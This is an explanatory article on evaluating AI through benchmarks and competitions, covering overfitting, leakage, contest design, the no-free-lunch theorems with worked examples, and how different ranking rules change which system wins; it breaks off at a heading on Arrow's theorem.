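# Benchmarks and competitions as ways of evaluating AI: ranking pressure, overfitting and the no-free-lunch principle

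## What a benchmark and a competition are

Benchmarks and competitions are the two main ways researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A benchmark is a set of test cases, such as images to label, questions to answer or games to play, on which researchers score a system. A competition is a time-limited event in which independent entrants attempt the same task, and the organisers rank them by a rule fixed in advance and declare a winner. Many well-known evaluations have been both. Unlike a competition, a benchmark does not have to produce a winner, and researchers disagree about which format more reliably shows what a system can do.

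### From a table of scores to a winner

Benchmarks and competitions both start from a score matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per test case. Here is an invented example with scores out of 100 for three game-playing programs.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Program B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Program C | 10 | 92 | 70 | 65 |

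The makers of a benchmark can publish just this table. A games studio whose product resembles Game 1 will then look at program A, one whose product resembles Game 3 will look at C, and one that must avoid a bad failure on any game will probably choose B. None of these studios needs to know which program is best overall, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

The organisers of a competition must rank the programs in the table to award a prize. They do this with a winning rule, which consists of the metric, the way scores from different test cases combine, and any limits on time or computing power. If the prize goes to the program with the highest average, A wins with 65, ahead of B (60) and C (just over 59). If it goes to the program that comes first in the most games, C wins with three out of four. If it goes to the program with the highest score in its worst game, B wins. Under any of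 these rules, a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell that A did very badly on Game 3.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. Organisers can publish the full matrix beside the ranking, and many benchmark papers report little more than an average. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, identifies aggregate measures such as mean accuracy as the most typical summary of a system's behaviour. But the usual outcomes still differ, according to *Codabench* (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a platform for running evaluations. A competition normally produces a single global ranking based on one score per team, while a benchmark produces a table of all submissions that readers can sort by several scores. The paper adds that competitors share little with one another, whereas a benchmark works best when contributors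 share as much as they can.

### Rival definitions

*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) clearly distinguishes benchmarks from competitions in games research. Volz and Naujoks began with the fact that commercial studios had largely ignored Monte-Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations, although it had done well in research for a decade and many competition programs used it. They thought one reason may have been the effort of finding out whether the method would suit a given game, since published results did not make its strengths and weaknesses clear. To discuss the problem, they separated three kinds of evaluation.

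A benchmark, under one definition, is a set of test cases that present a system with artificial challenges, ideally including every type it will face in its intended application. A benchmark in this strict sense shows a system's strengths and weaknesses and does not have to include an overall ranking.

A milestone challenge is a single, narrowly defined problem at the edge of what research can do. An early example is chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A later one is StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019. In the score matrix, a milestone is one column, usually with only one AI system in it. The result shows that a machine can solve the problem but does little to explain why, because the winning systems tend to combine many components, are expensive to run and have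 no rival for comparison.

Volz and Naujoks write that competition software usually contains a collection of challenges and would make a good basis for a benchmark, but that the need to produce a winner makes competitions unsuitable for drawing general conclusions. When they reviewed the competitions at a 2019 conference on games research, they found that most measured in-game score. Each competition also ran on its own software, which made it impractical to test the same set of programs in several of them.

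Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, define a competition as a task with an objective function for ranking solutions, on which independent teams make many attempts in parallel during a limited period. Volz and Naujoks also include ranking in their definition, but not the time limit or the parallel attempts. Sculley and colleagues rely on these two features to argue that competitions are now the better format, because every entrant meets the task while it is still new. Nearly all of them work at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs such contests, so they have experience as organisers and a stake in the format.

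The two definitions classify some cases differently. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, notes that the organisers ran the match as a formal competition with a prize of one million US dollars. Volz and Naujoks class such a match as a milestone challenge. It also falls outside the definition of Sculley and colleagues, because there were no independent teams working on the problem in parallel.

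Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues (2025) use a third vocabulary in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a handbook for contest organisers. "Contest" is their general word, a "competition" is a contest decided by a panel of judges, and a "challenge" is an event with a deadline, a scoring metric, a total ranking and winners. Volz and Naujoks, Sculley and colleagues, and most other researchers call this last kind of event a competition. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) compare the terms in *Competition platforms*, a chapter of the same handbook, and admit that exceptions are unavoidable, the most obvious being "Kaggle Competitions".

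The disagreement about benchmarks is about more than vocabulary. The handbook defines a benchmark as an ongoing evaluation under well-defined conditions, for the purpose of standardised comparison. Cohn defines it as a dataset on which people evaluate different techniques. Burden and colleagues hold that benchmarks are inherently built to compare systems, and they count competitions as a form of benchmark, with the robot football tournament RoboCup as their example. If competitions are a kind of benchmark, the two can't be contrasted. Volz and Naujoks use the term more narrowly, for an evaluation that doesn't need a ranking, and their criticism of competitions has a definite meaning only in this sense.

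### Training data, test data and what can go wrong

Most machine learning contests follow the Common Task Framework. According to Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, it consists of public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores the competitors' programs on hidden test data. Albrecht and colleagues write that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted the framework in 1986 to advance machine translation.

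A program learns from training data, which are examples with known answers. The test data are hidden because a large model can come close to memorising the examples it trains on, so its score on them means little. A program overfits when it learns the accidents of its examples along with the pattern behind them, and then does worse on new ones. Evaluators therefore keep some data apart as a holdout set and score the finished program on that. As Sculley and colleagues explain, this method assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, so that regularities in the training data also hold in the test data, though people often treat this assumption as minor. When it holds, the holdout score is a reasonable estimate of how the program will do on future cases of the same kind.

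The estimate is most reliable when nobody has used the holdout set before. Developers who check their test score, change the program and check again are using the test data to make decisions, and after enough rounds they may be fitting the program to that set. The program has overfit to the test if its gains on that set do not carry over to new cases of the same kind.

Leakage is a separate fault in which a system gains, by any route, test information it should not have. It can happen without repeated attempts or bad intentions. One case that Sculley and colleagues report from past contests involved medical images on which someone had hand-drawn a circle around a worrying patch of skin. A program can score well on such images by finding the circles. Researchers call it contamination when the test data themselves appear in the training data.

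Training and testing are harder to separate in games. Many game-playing programs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, points out that researchers usually train and evaluate these agents in the same environment, so an agent can memorise good actions without learning anything useful elsewhere. The General Video Game Playing Competition, one of the contests in Cohn's survey, addressed this by testing programs on ten new games that only the organisers knew.

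### The life of a contest

Organisers start work on a contest months before anyone enters it. Albrecht and colleagues describe how they settle the scientific question, obtain and prepare the data, and then run a rehearsal among themselves or with mock participants. The rehearsal should show whether the data suffice to solve the problem and whether some trivial method already solves it. It also produces the split of the data into training and test sets, the choice of metric and a baseline solution for entrants to beat. Organisers usually run the contest on a third-party platform instead of building their own website. Of the 367 contests in 2023 that offered meaningful prize money or had a link to a conference, 317 used such a platform, according to a count cited by Ustyuzhanin and Carlens.

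In the open phase that follows, entrants download the training data, build their programs and submit either a file of predictions or code that the organisers run on data the entrants never see. A public leaderboard ranks the scores while the contest is on. Organisers normally cap the number of submissions, since an entrant with unlimited tries could work out the hidden answers by trial and error. They also have to forbid teams from getting round the cap by registering several times under different names. The organisers make a final assessment after the deadline. If it uses data that played no part in the public scores, its result is called the private leaderboard, and that decides the winner.

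The details vary between contests. *Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (2024) describes one with a first prize of €500 and a free conference registration. From 15 May to 15 June, entrants could submit five sets of predictions a day, which were scored for the leaderboard against 20 percent of the true answers. Over the next two weeks, each entrant could make three more submissions in total. These were scored against all the answers, and the best one counted. A team could therefore test its predictions up to 160 times against answers that also counted in the final score.

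The separation was cleaner in a 2020 contest on predicting radiotherapy doses. According to *OpenKBP* (2020), teams compared themselves on a public leaderboard for three months. On 22 May the organisers released a new dataset, gave the teams ten days to submit predictions and scored them on a hidden leaderboard. The final ranking came out on 5 June. A contest on simulating fluid flow took other precautions. According to *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025), the organisers adjusted the set-up in response to participants' feedback during a five-week warm-up, which was followed by ten weeks of development. For the final ranking they ran every submission several times and reported means and standard deviations.

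### Where the formats mix

Most large evaluations change format at some point. ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, is the standard example of a benchmark. Sculley and colleagues call it canonical, and Burden and colleagues call it archetypal. It was also the basis of an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which Xu and colleagues list among the competitions that have mattered most to machine learning. The contest used the same sort of photographs as the benchmark but added a date, a ranking and a winner.

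According to Cohn, competitions commonly become benchmarks because other researchers keep using the test datasets after the organisers release them. Xu and colleagues deliberately turned a 2020 contest on classifying the nodes of a network into a standing benchmark called AutoGraph, and uploaded the winners' solutions as its first entries. Benchmarks can also become competitions. The Konwinski Prize is a contest version of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software faults for AI systems to repair. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on faults that people reported in the meantime.

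A benchmark with a permanent leaderboard is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues suggest viewing benchmarks as "a never-ending competition", and their technical settings support this view. Their simplified configuration file based on AutoGraph sorts results by accuracy, highest first, and allows 100 submissions a day, up to a total of 1,000. The daily limit is twenty times that of the Volvo contest. Any published ranking, including a benchmark's, creates ranking pressure, which is the incentive to do whatever raises one's position, whether or not it improves the ability under test.

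### The claim of 2020

Volz and Naujoks claim that competitions, because they must define winning criteria, end up "implicitly prioritising specific types of approaches and risking overfitting". Benchmarks, they say, aim at an unbiased assessment in different contexts and can do so without a final ranking. They connect this with the "no free lunch" principle, roughly the idea that no method is best at everything. Their claim has framed much of the argument since.

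The claim is milder in context than when quoted alone. Volz and Naujoks call competitions great drivers of research and want them to continue. They also warn that benchmarks can have the same problem. If reviewers accepted only papers that improved some benchmark score, they argue, researchers would overfit to that score and fill the literature with small modifications of existing algorithms. The claim also combines two propositions, each of which could be true or false regardless of the other.

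1. Winning criteria favour particular approaches.
2. Ranking invites overfitting.

Evidence for the first would come from keeping the entrants fixed and changing the rule. Volz and Naujoks give the example of a competition that allows programs a set time for each decision (40 milliseconds, in one case they mention). A ranking under that limit may not hold when the same programs have more time. If a different kind of system wins when the limit, the metric or the method of averaging changes, the rule partly determined which kind won. The invented table above was constructed to show this effect, and real entrants might keep the same order under any sensible rule.

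Testing the second proposition means scoring ranked systems again on new cases of the same kind and checking whether their gains persist. A drop would not be conclusive, because repeated use of one test set can cause overfitting even when nobody publishes a ranking. The test therefore needs to compare systems whose makers were competing for a rank with systems whose makers were not, where both groups had equal access to the test data.

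## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about ranking

The "no free lunch" principle in Volz and Naujoks's claim is named after a family of mathematical theorems about search. Mathematicians proved that, under certain exact conditions, all methods are equally good on average, so ranking them by average performance would produce a tie. The popular version, that no method is best at everything, is looser. Real evaluations rarely meet the theorems' conditions, but the theorems still show how much a ranking depends on the choice of test cases.

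### The theorem of 1997

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied black-box search, in which an algorithm looks for the best item in a large collection and can learn about an item only by evaluating it. The items might be settings for a game-playing program, which can be judged only by running the program with them. Wolpert and Macready proved that a sensible search method does no better than a silly one when performance is averaged over every possible problem. For example, if the goal is to find the highest point in a landscape, an algorithm that climbs does no better than one that descends, averaged over all possible landscapes.

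The theorems concern search over a finite set X of n points. A problem is a function f that gives each point one of v possible values. (Both n and v are finite on any computer, because a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits.) The set of all such functions, F, has vⁿ members, so with four points and two values there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. An algorithm a picks a point, evaluates f there, and uses what it has found so far to pick each later point, never repeating one. After m evaluations it has a list of m values, L(f, m, a). A performance measure c turns this list into a number, such as the best value found.

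The theorem holds for any two algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m, any performance measure c and any number k. In a form close to the one given by Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, it reads:

Σ δ(k, c(L(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(L(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over all functions f in F. The symbol δ is 1 if the two quantities in its brackets are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which an algorithm scores exactly k. These counts are equal for every k. The two algorithms therefore have the same average score, the same number of excellent results and the same number of terrible ones. Counting each function once amounts to assuming that all functions are equally likely.

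Two features of this setting limit what an evaluator can conclude from the theorem. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, although many real algorithms return to points they have already visited. They also leave out running time. A contest that gives each program 40 milliseconds per decision partly measures speed, and the theorem has no bearing on which program is faster.

The proof works by counting functions. Across all the functions in F, every value occurs equally often at each point, so no first choice of point is better than another. After an algorithm has evaluated some points, the functions that agree with the values found still include every possible combination of values at the remaining points. Those values therefore don't help predict the next one, and no way of choosing the next point is better than any other. Any given list of m values comes from exactly vⁿ⁻ᵐ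 functions, whichever algorithm is used. Since performance depends only on the list, all algorithms have the same average performance over F.

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, worked through the case of four points and two values in full. Sroka ran all 24 orders of visiting the points on all 16 functions and counted the evaluations needed to find a 0, scoring the function without a 0 as four. Every order needed 30 evaluations in total, but the orders differed on individual functions. When the only 0 was at point 4, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 needed four evaluations and the order 4, 3, 2, 1 needed one. When the only 0 was at point 1, the results were reversed.

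### The counterpart for learning from examples

Most AI benchmarks test systems that learn from data, and a related theorem applies to these. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) deals with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the result applies when the labels contain no noise, performance is measured by the share of wrong answers, and the test uses only inputs absent from the training set. Under these conditions, there is no reason to prefer one learning algorithm to another without making assumptions about the problem.

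Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, in which a researcher compares learning methods on held-out data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. Over all possible problems, the two procedures beat each other equally often.

Wolpert's theorem applies to leaderboards too, since choosing the leader on held-out data is much the same as cross-validation. The theorem averages over all possible labellings. If these are all equally likely, the labels of the training examples give no information about any other label, so every method is guessing on new inputs and can lead on the held-back data only by luck. Holdout testing assumes instead that old and new cases share a pattern, and the theorem shows that evaluators can't do without some form of that assumption.

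### An example with four functions

A smaller example with four points and four functions shows the connection with ranking. Each function has its single optimum at a different point. One algorithm scans forwards from point 1 and the other backwards from point 4. The table gives the number of evaluations each algorithm needs to reach each function's optimum.

| Position of the optimum | Forward scan | Backward scan |
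|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Point 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Point 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Point 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average over all four | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average over points 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The algorithms tie over the whole set. Any algorithm that never repeats a point averages 2.5 evaluations here. Igel and Toussaint give a general formula for the average, (n + 1)/(s + 1), where n is the number of points and s is the number of optimal ones. With four points and one optimum, this is 5/2.

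If the organisers of a contest keep only the functions with optima at points 1 and 2, the forward scan wins, needing an average of 1.5 evaluations to the backward scan's 3.5. If they keep the other two functions instead, the backward scan wins by the same margin. The algorithms are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on which functions the organisers choose.

That choice might be reasonable. If the optima in some practical application tend to lie near the start, a contest on the first two functions identifies the right algorithm for it. A contest on all four would be fairer in one sense, but it would not help the user choose an algorithm.

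### Which sets of problems produce a tie

The tie in the example covers only four of the 16 possible functions from four points to two values. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which sets of functions produce such ties, a result known as the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally over the set on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

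A permutation π reorders the points of the search space. Applying it to a function f gives a new function, f∘π, with the same values at different points. A set of functions is closed under permutation if it contains f∘π for every f in the set and every permutation π. The four functions in the example form a closed set, since each has one optimal value and three ordinary ones, and a permutation can only turn it into one of the four. The set with optima at points 1 and 2 is not closed, because some permutations move the optimum to point 3 or 4, and the set doesn't contain those functions.

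*On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, counts the closed sets. Two functions can be turned into each other by shuffling exactly when they use each value the same number of times. This divides all functions into classes, and a closed set must contain all or none of each class. With four points and the values 0 and 1, there are five classes, one for each possible number of 1s from zero to four. Each class is either in or out, so 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of functions are closed, which is fewer than one in 2,000.

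The share of sets that are closed falls rapidly as problems grow. With eight points and two values, 511 of more than 10⁷⁷ sets are closed, a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. In general, n points and v values give 2ᵏ − 1 closed sets, where k is the number of ways to choose n objects from n + v − 1.

These numbers are less decisive than they look, because nobody picks a set of problems at random, and the sets that matter in practice could still be among the few closed ones. Igel and Toussaint recognised this and gave a second, more persuasive argument. In most real problems, some points are neighbours. For example, two settings of a program may differ by one small adjustment, or two delivery routes by the order of two stops. Neighbouring points also tend to have fairly similar values. Shuffling the values can destroy that similarity, just as shuffling the heights on a map could put a mountain top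 next to the sea.

Igel and Toussaint turned this idea into two precise conditions. The first concerns steepness, the difference in value between neighbours. Some shuffle of the function with the widest range of values will put its highest and lowest values next to each other, so a set isn't closed if none of its functions is that steep. The second concerns local minima, which are points with lower values than all their neighbours. A set isn't closed if all its functions have fewer local minima than shuffling could produce. For strings of n bits, where neighbours differ in one bit, shuffling can produce up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ local minima, which is half of all the points. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when a practitioner can rule out functions this rugged.

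### Unequal probabilities

Real test cases are seldom equally likely or equally important. Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to this situation by giving each function f a probability p(f). All algorithms then tie if and only if functions that are reshufflings of each other have the same probability. The tie holds even if functions that are not reshufflings of each other have different probabilities.

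The tie between the two scans can break when the four functions are not equally likely. If the optimum is at points 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the forward scan needs 2 evaluations on average and the backward scan needs 3. The forward scan is now the better algorithm, even though the set of functions is the same. The weights that a benchmark gives to different kinds of task can have the same effect.

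Igel and Toussaint also showed that probabilities chosen at random would have zero chance of meeting the condition. Like the count of closed sets, this result does not describe how real problems arise. But it means that an exact tie requires a very precise balance of probabilities, and it is hard to think of a reason why a practical field would have one.

Wolpert and Macready anticipated much of this in 1997. They agreed that no practitioner faces a uniform mixture of all problems, but warned that this alone is no reason to trust a particular algorithm. Problems may have structure, but someone has to know what it is and build it into the method. They supported this with a further theorem showing that algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to problems.

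They also offered a geometric picture, in which the probabilities of all the problems form an arrow in a space with one dimension for each function, and an algorithm is another arrow in the same space. The algorithm performs well to the extent that the two arrows point the same way. On this view, decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, have produced algorithms aligned with the particular tours researchers care about. Entrants in a long-running competition should likewise come to suit the mixture of test cases its organisers use, even if nobody writes that mixture down.

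### How much a broken tie is worth

Real problem sets are hardly ever closed. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) points out that this guarantees only that at least one pair of algorithms differs on at least one performance measure. The measure could be a strange one and the difference could be tiny, so the failure of closure doesn't imply that there is a best algorithm or that a contest will find it.

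The four-point example shows this if the organisers keep only the functions with optima at points 1 and 4. This set isn't closed, yet the forward and backward scans still tie at 2.5. An algorithm that starts with points 1 and 4 would average 1.5 and beat both, but a contest between the two scans would not include it. Igel and Toussaint similarly conceded that breaking the condition allows a "Free Appetizer", which is less than a free lunch.

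Marshall and Hinton also questioned the assumption that algorithms never revisit a point. A search that revisits points is equivalent to a non-repeating search of a larger space in which some points are copies of others. Because copies must have the same value, the set of functions on this larger space isn't closed under permutation, so algorithms can again differ in performance. These differences don't necessarily favor sophisticated methods. If nothing is known about the problem, a random search that never repeats itself can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen search that does, because repeats waste evaluations.

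They concluded that if an algorithm beats this plain, non-repeating search on one set of problems, that is no evidence that it will do so on a different set whose relationship to the first is unknown. The makers of a benchmark usually know something about that relationship, because they have some reason to think that its test cases resemble the cases people care about. The value of a high score on a leaderboard depends on how good that reason is.

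### Exceptions in games

Much of the dispute about competitions concerns games, where the case for applying the theorem is weaker. General video game playing is the task of writing one program that can play many games, including games it has never seen. It would be pointless if all methods were equal, but Ashlock and colleagues argued in 2017 that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to it. The case for this is strong, because people design video games so that actions have fairly predictable effects and players can improve by learning. Randomly reshuffling which actions lead to which rewards would destroy nearly all of that, and hardly anyone would call the result a game. The set of games that people play is therefore very unlikely to be closed under permutation, and one program can be better than another across most of it.

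A contest can also have a winner on a closed set if its rule compares the entrants with one another. Suppose the forward scan competes on the four functions against a scan in the order 4, 1, 2, 3. The forward scan reaches the optimum one evaluation sooner when the optimum is at point 1, 2 or 3, and three evaluations later when it is at point 4. Both algorithms average 2.5 evaluations, but if the winner is the one that is faster on more functions, the forward scan wins by three to one. Wolpert and Macready discussed this kind of imbalance in their 1997 paper. Their theorem, which covers only measures that depend on an algorithm's own results, allows this because a count of wins also depends on the rival's results.

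In 2005, Wolpert and Macready described a more fundamental exception in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*. They considered self-play, in which a program uses a limited number of training games to choose a champion strategy. The champion's score is its payoff against the most damaging reply an opponent could make, which may never have come up in training. The original theorem requires performance to depend only on values the algorithm has already seen. Self-play scored this way breaks that condition, so some methods of choosing a champion are better than others, even on average over all possible games.

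In the paper's small example, a player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination pays the player either ½ or 1, which gives 16 possible games. Suppose the player has seen one reply to each move in training, and move 1 paid ½ while move 2 paid 1. Move 1 now guarantees exactly ½. Move 2 guarantees either ½ or 1, depending on the unseen reply, and these are equally likely across the games that remain possible, so its expected guarantee is ¾. A rule that chooses move 2 will therefore beat a rule that chooses move 1 on average, and the player needs no special knowledge of the game to see this.

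How a player uses its training games also matters. Suppose it has as many training games as there are replies to each move. It can test every reply to a single move, which shows exactly what that move guarantees, or it can test one reply to each of many moves. When the number of replies is large and payoffs can take any value between 0 and 1, the first method gives a guarantee about 37 percent higher than no training does, while the second gives almost no improvement.

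This exception matters because self-play is important in game research, but it depends on judging the champion by its worst possible result. If a contest instead scores programs by their average over a set of games, the tie again depends on whether that set is closed. Wolpert and Macready found that the tie also returns in models of biological evolution, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion.

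### The argument from simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues made a broader argument in 2023, about machine learning in general. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. No program much shorter than the string itself can print a typical string of a million coin tosses, so its complexity is high.

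Almost all strings are patternless. There are too few short programs to describe them all, and fewer than one string in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The same holds for functions, so the no-free-lunch theorems average overwhelmingly over patternless ones. Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data are very different because their labels compress well, and that learning systems such as neural networks share a bias toward simple patterns. They used compression to derive guarantees about how well models would do on new data, which were informative even across different kinds of data. If they are right, a single learning method can be good at a very wide range of real tasks, and a high rank on one varied set of tasks is some evidence of how well a method will do on others.

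One difficulty with this argument is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its exact value depends on the programming language one chooses. A more important difficulty for ranking is that a shared preference for simplicity explains why several methods all beat guessing, but not which of them is better. Entrants near the top of a modern leaderboard usually all beat guessing, and they may still differ in which kinds of simple pattern they learn most easily. The argument is a good answer to the idea that all methods are equal in practice, but a weaker one to the idea that different methods suit different tasks.

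### Departures that come from scoring

Sroka's experiments raise the possibility that the way a benchmark is built can also create a difference between methods. After confirming the tie on the 16 functions, Sroka built two more test sets by adding and subtracting the same functions. The average efficiency of the search orders fell by about a third of the full scale, and their relative performance changed from function to function. Sroka interprets this as a local violation of the no-free-lunch theorem.

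One of the paper's own examples suggests a different explanation. It uses the search order 1, 3, 4, 2 and a function with values 1, 0, 1, 1, which is the sum of two simpler functions with values 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1. Sroka reports that this order finds the minimum of the sum in three evaluations but needs four for the function on its own. These are the same function, and the order reaches its only 0 last, at point 2, so it must need four evaluations in both cases. The figure of three comes from adding the one evaluation needed for the first component to the two needed for the second, so the difference reflects a change in the scoring method rather than in the problems.

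The paper's statistical test doesn't change this reading. It finds a very clear difference between the average scores of the original test set and those of the other two, but a difference between sets of scores doesn't establish that one search order is better than another.

Sroka also found gaps between search orders on larger problems, with 10 to 100 points. With 30 points, the best and worst orders were 22 to 30 percentage points apart. But the samples were small, with 50 functions for the 30-point problems and just three functions and three search orders for the 100-point ones. Some order will do best on almost any small sample, even if all of them tie over the full set. To show a lasting advantage, one would have to draw new functions of the same type and see whether the same order won again.

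These results don't contradict the theorem, which does not imply that methods will tie on a handful of functions or under a scoring method that combines several functions. They are more useful as a warning to people who build benchmarks, because a seemingly harmless step such as adding up the scores for the parts of a task can change which methods look good.

### What this means for competitions and benchmarks

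The theorems establish that every ranking depends on a choice of problems. A statement such as "program A is the best game player" can be true or false only relative to a set of games and a weight for each. Organisers make this choice when they collect the test cases, even if they don't state it. This supports part of Volz and Naujoks's first proposition, that winning criteria favour particular approaches, but the theorems show this only for the choice of test cases, not for the rest of the winning criteria.

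The theorems don't show that all methods are equal on real problems. That would require real problems to form a closed set, with equal probabilities within each class, and there is good reason to think they do not. Rankings can still be useful. In the invented table at the start, program B scored 60 on every game. A fourth program that scored 50 on every game would rank below B under any weighting of those games, so a studio choosing between the two would have a clear reason to pick B. We still couldn't be certain which program would do better on a fifth game. How far the ranking carries over depends on how much that game resembles the other four, and we can't learn that from a theorem.

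The theorems create as much difficulty for benchmarks as for competitions. A benchmark is informative only because its test cases favour some search methods over others. Volz and Naujoks want benchmarks to assess systems without bias, but if that meant favouring no method on average, only closed sets of test cases would qualify. Every method gets the same average score on a closed set, so the results would give no basis for choosing one. The sensible aim, which fits Volz and Naujoks's own definition of a benchmark, is for the test cases to favour methods in the same way as the intended application does.

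Readers of a full score matrix can apply their own weights, like the studios in the opening example, but only to the columns that exist. If the benchmark's makers left out puzzle games or included ten nearly identical racing games, the table reflects that decision even if nobody computes a ranking from it. Publishing the matrix without naming a winner leaves the weighting to readers, but the makers still choose which games to include, and that is the choice the theorems are about.

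People who appeal to "no free lunch" in debates about evaluation usually mean complementarity, the observation that different methods do best on different test cases. This is logically separate from the theorem. The theorem would remain true even if one program beat all its rivals on every game ever sold, since the games it lost could all be patternless ones that nobody would play. Complementarity can also exist on sets that are nowhere near closed. It depends on the particular methods and tasks, so researchers have to measure it, as some have done by running many game-playing programs on the same collection of games. A single ranking leaves out information that users need when there is a lot of complementarity. It leaves out very little when one system leads on nearly every test case, and the theorem is then no reason to distrust it.

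## How the winning rule selects a type of system

Test cases are only one part of a winning rule. Organisers also decide how to combine the scores and what conditions entrants must meet, and either decision can change the winner even if the test cases stay the same.

### Five rules for one table

Here are three new invented programs, unrelated to the ones in the earlier table, with scores out of 100 on five tasks.

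| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Program B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Program C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Five common rules turn this table into the following results. A low average rank is better than a high one.

| | Mean score | Worst score | Average rank | Points by place | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
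| Program A | 64 | 40 | 2.2 | 95 | 0 |
| Program B | 58 | 50 | 1.6 | 104 | 2 |
| Program C | 55 | 55 | 2.2 | 91 | 1 |

A has the highest mean score because its big leads on two tasks make up for poor results on the other three. Ranking by the mean therefore rewards specialists, provided their speciality offers enough points. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the mean as the "unspoken utilitarian" rule of most benchmarks. As in utilitarian ethics, only the total matters, regardless of how it is distributed.

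Ranking systems by their worst score puts C first, because it is middling on every task. This suits a user for whom any failure is serious. It also makes the ranking depend heavily on one task, and if that task has faulty answers, the whole ranking becomes less reliable.

B wins under average rank, also known as the Borda count, which averages each program's places across the tasks. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so A's 40-point lead over B on task 1 counts for no more than C's five-point lead over B on task 5. The rule favours a system that is slightly better than most of its rivals on most tasks. Pavão recommends it to contest organisers because, in experiments on machine learning benchmarks, its rankings were stable and carried over well to new tasks.

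B also wins when programs earn points by place, here 25 for first place on a task, 18 for second and 15 for third. Compared with average rank, this rule favors a program that sometimes wins a task. A first and a third place earn 40 points, while two second places earn 36, although the average rank is 2 in both cases.

The last column compares the programs two at a time. B is ahead of A on three of the five tasks and ahead of C on four, so it beats both. C is also ahead of A on three tasks, so A, the winner under the mean, loses to both of the other programs.

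None of these rules is a mistake, and the choice between them matters only because the programs have different strengths.

### When other entrants change the order

Under some rules, whether one program ranks above another depends on which others entered. The General Video Game AI competition, in which programs play games they have never seen, uses such a rule. The organisers sort the entrants on each game by how often they won, then by score, then by the length of the game (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *General Video Game AI*). The first ten on each game receive 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the highest total over all the games wins.

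Suppose that only programs A and B enter such a contest, with the five tasks as its games. A comes first on two games and second on three, which gives it 104 points. B comes first on three and second on two, and wins with 111.

Adding two programs, D and E, changes the result. D scores 80 on each of the first two games, E scores 70 on each, and both score only 10 on the other three. They push B from second place to fourth on games 1 and 2, where it now earns 12 points a game instead of 18. A still has 104 points, but B falls to 99 and loses, even though A and B played exactly as before and the new programs came nowhere near winning.

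Average rank has the same weakness. When only A and B compete, B leads with an average rank of 1.4 to A's 1.6. After D and E join, B's average worsens to 2.2 while A's stays at 1.6, so A leads. A team could exploit this by entering extra programs designed to finish just ahead of a rival on the rival's weaker games. The mean and the worst score don't have this weakness, because they depend only on a program's own results.

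The effect also appears in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used published results from HELM, a large evaluation of language models, on an exam with 57 subjects. For high school world history, they took the 15 most accurate models and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of answer. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude-3-Opus down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. The models are old, but the same arithmetic would apply to newer ones.

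### Arrow's theorem

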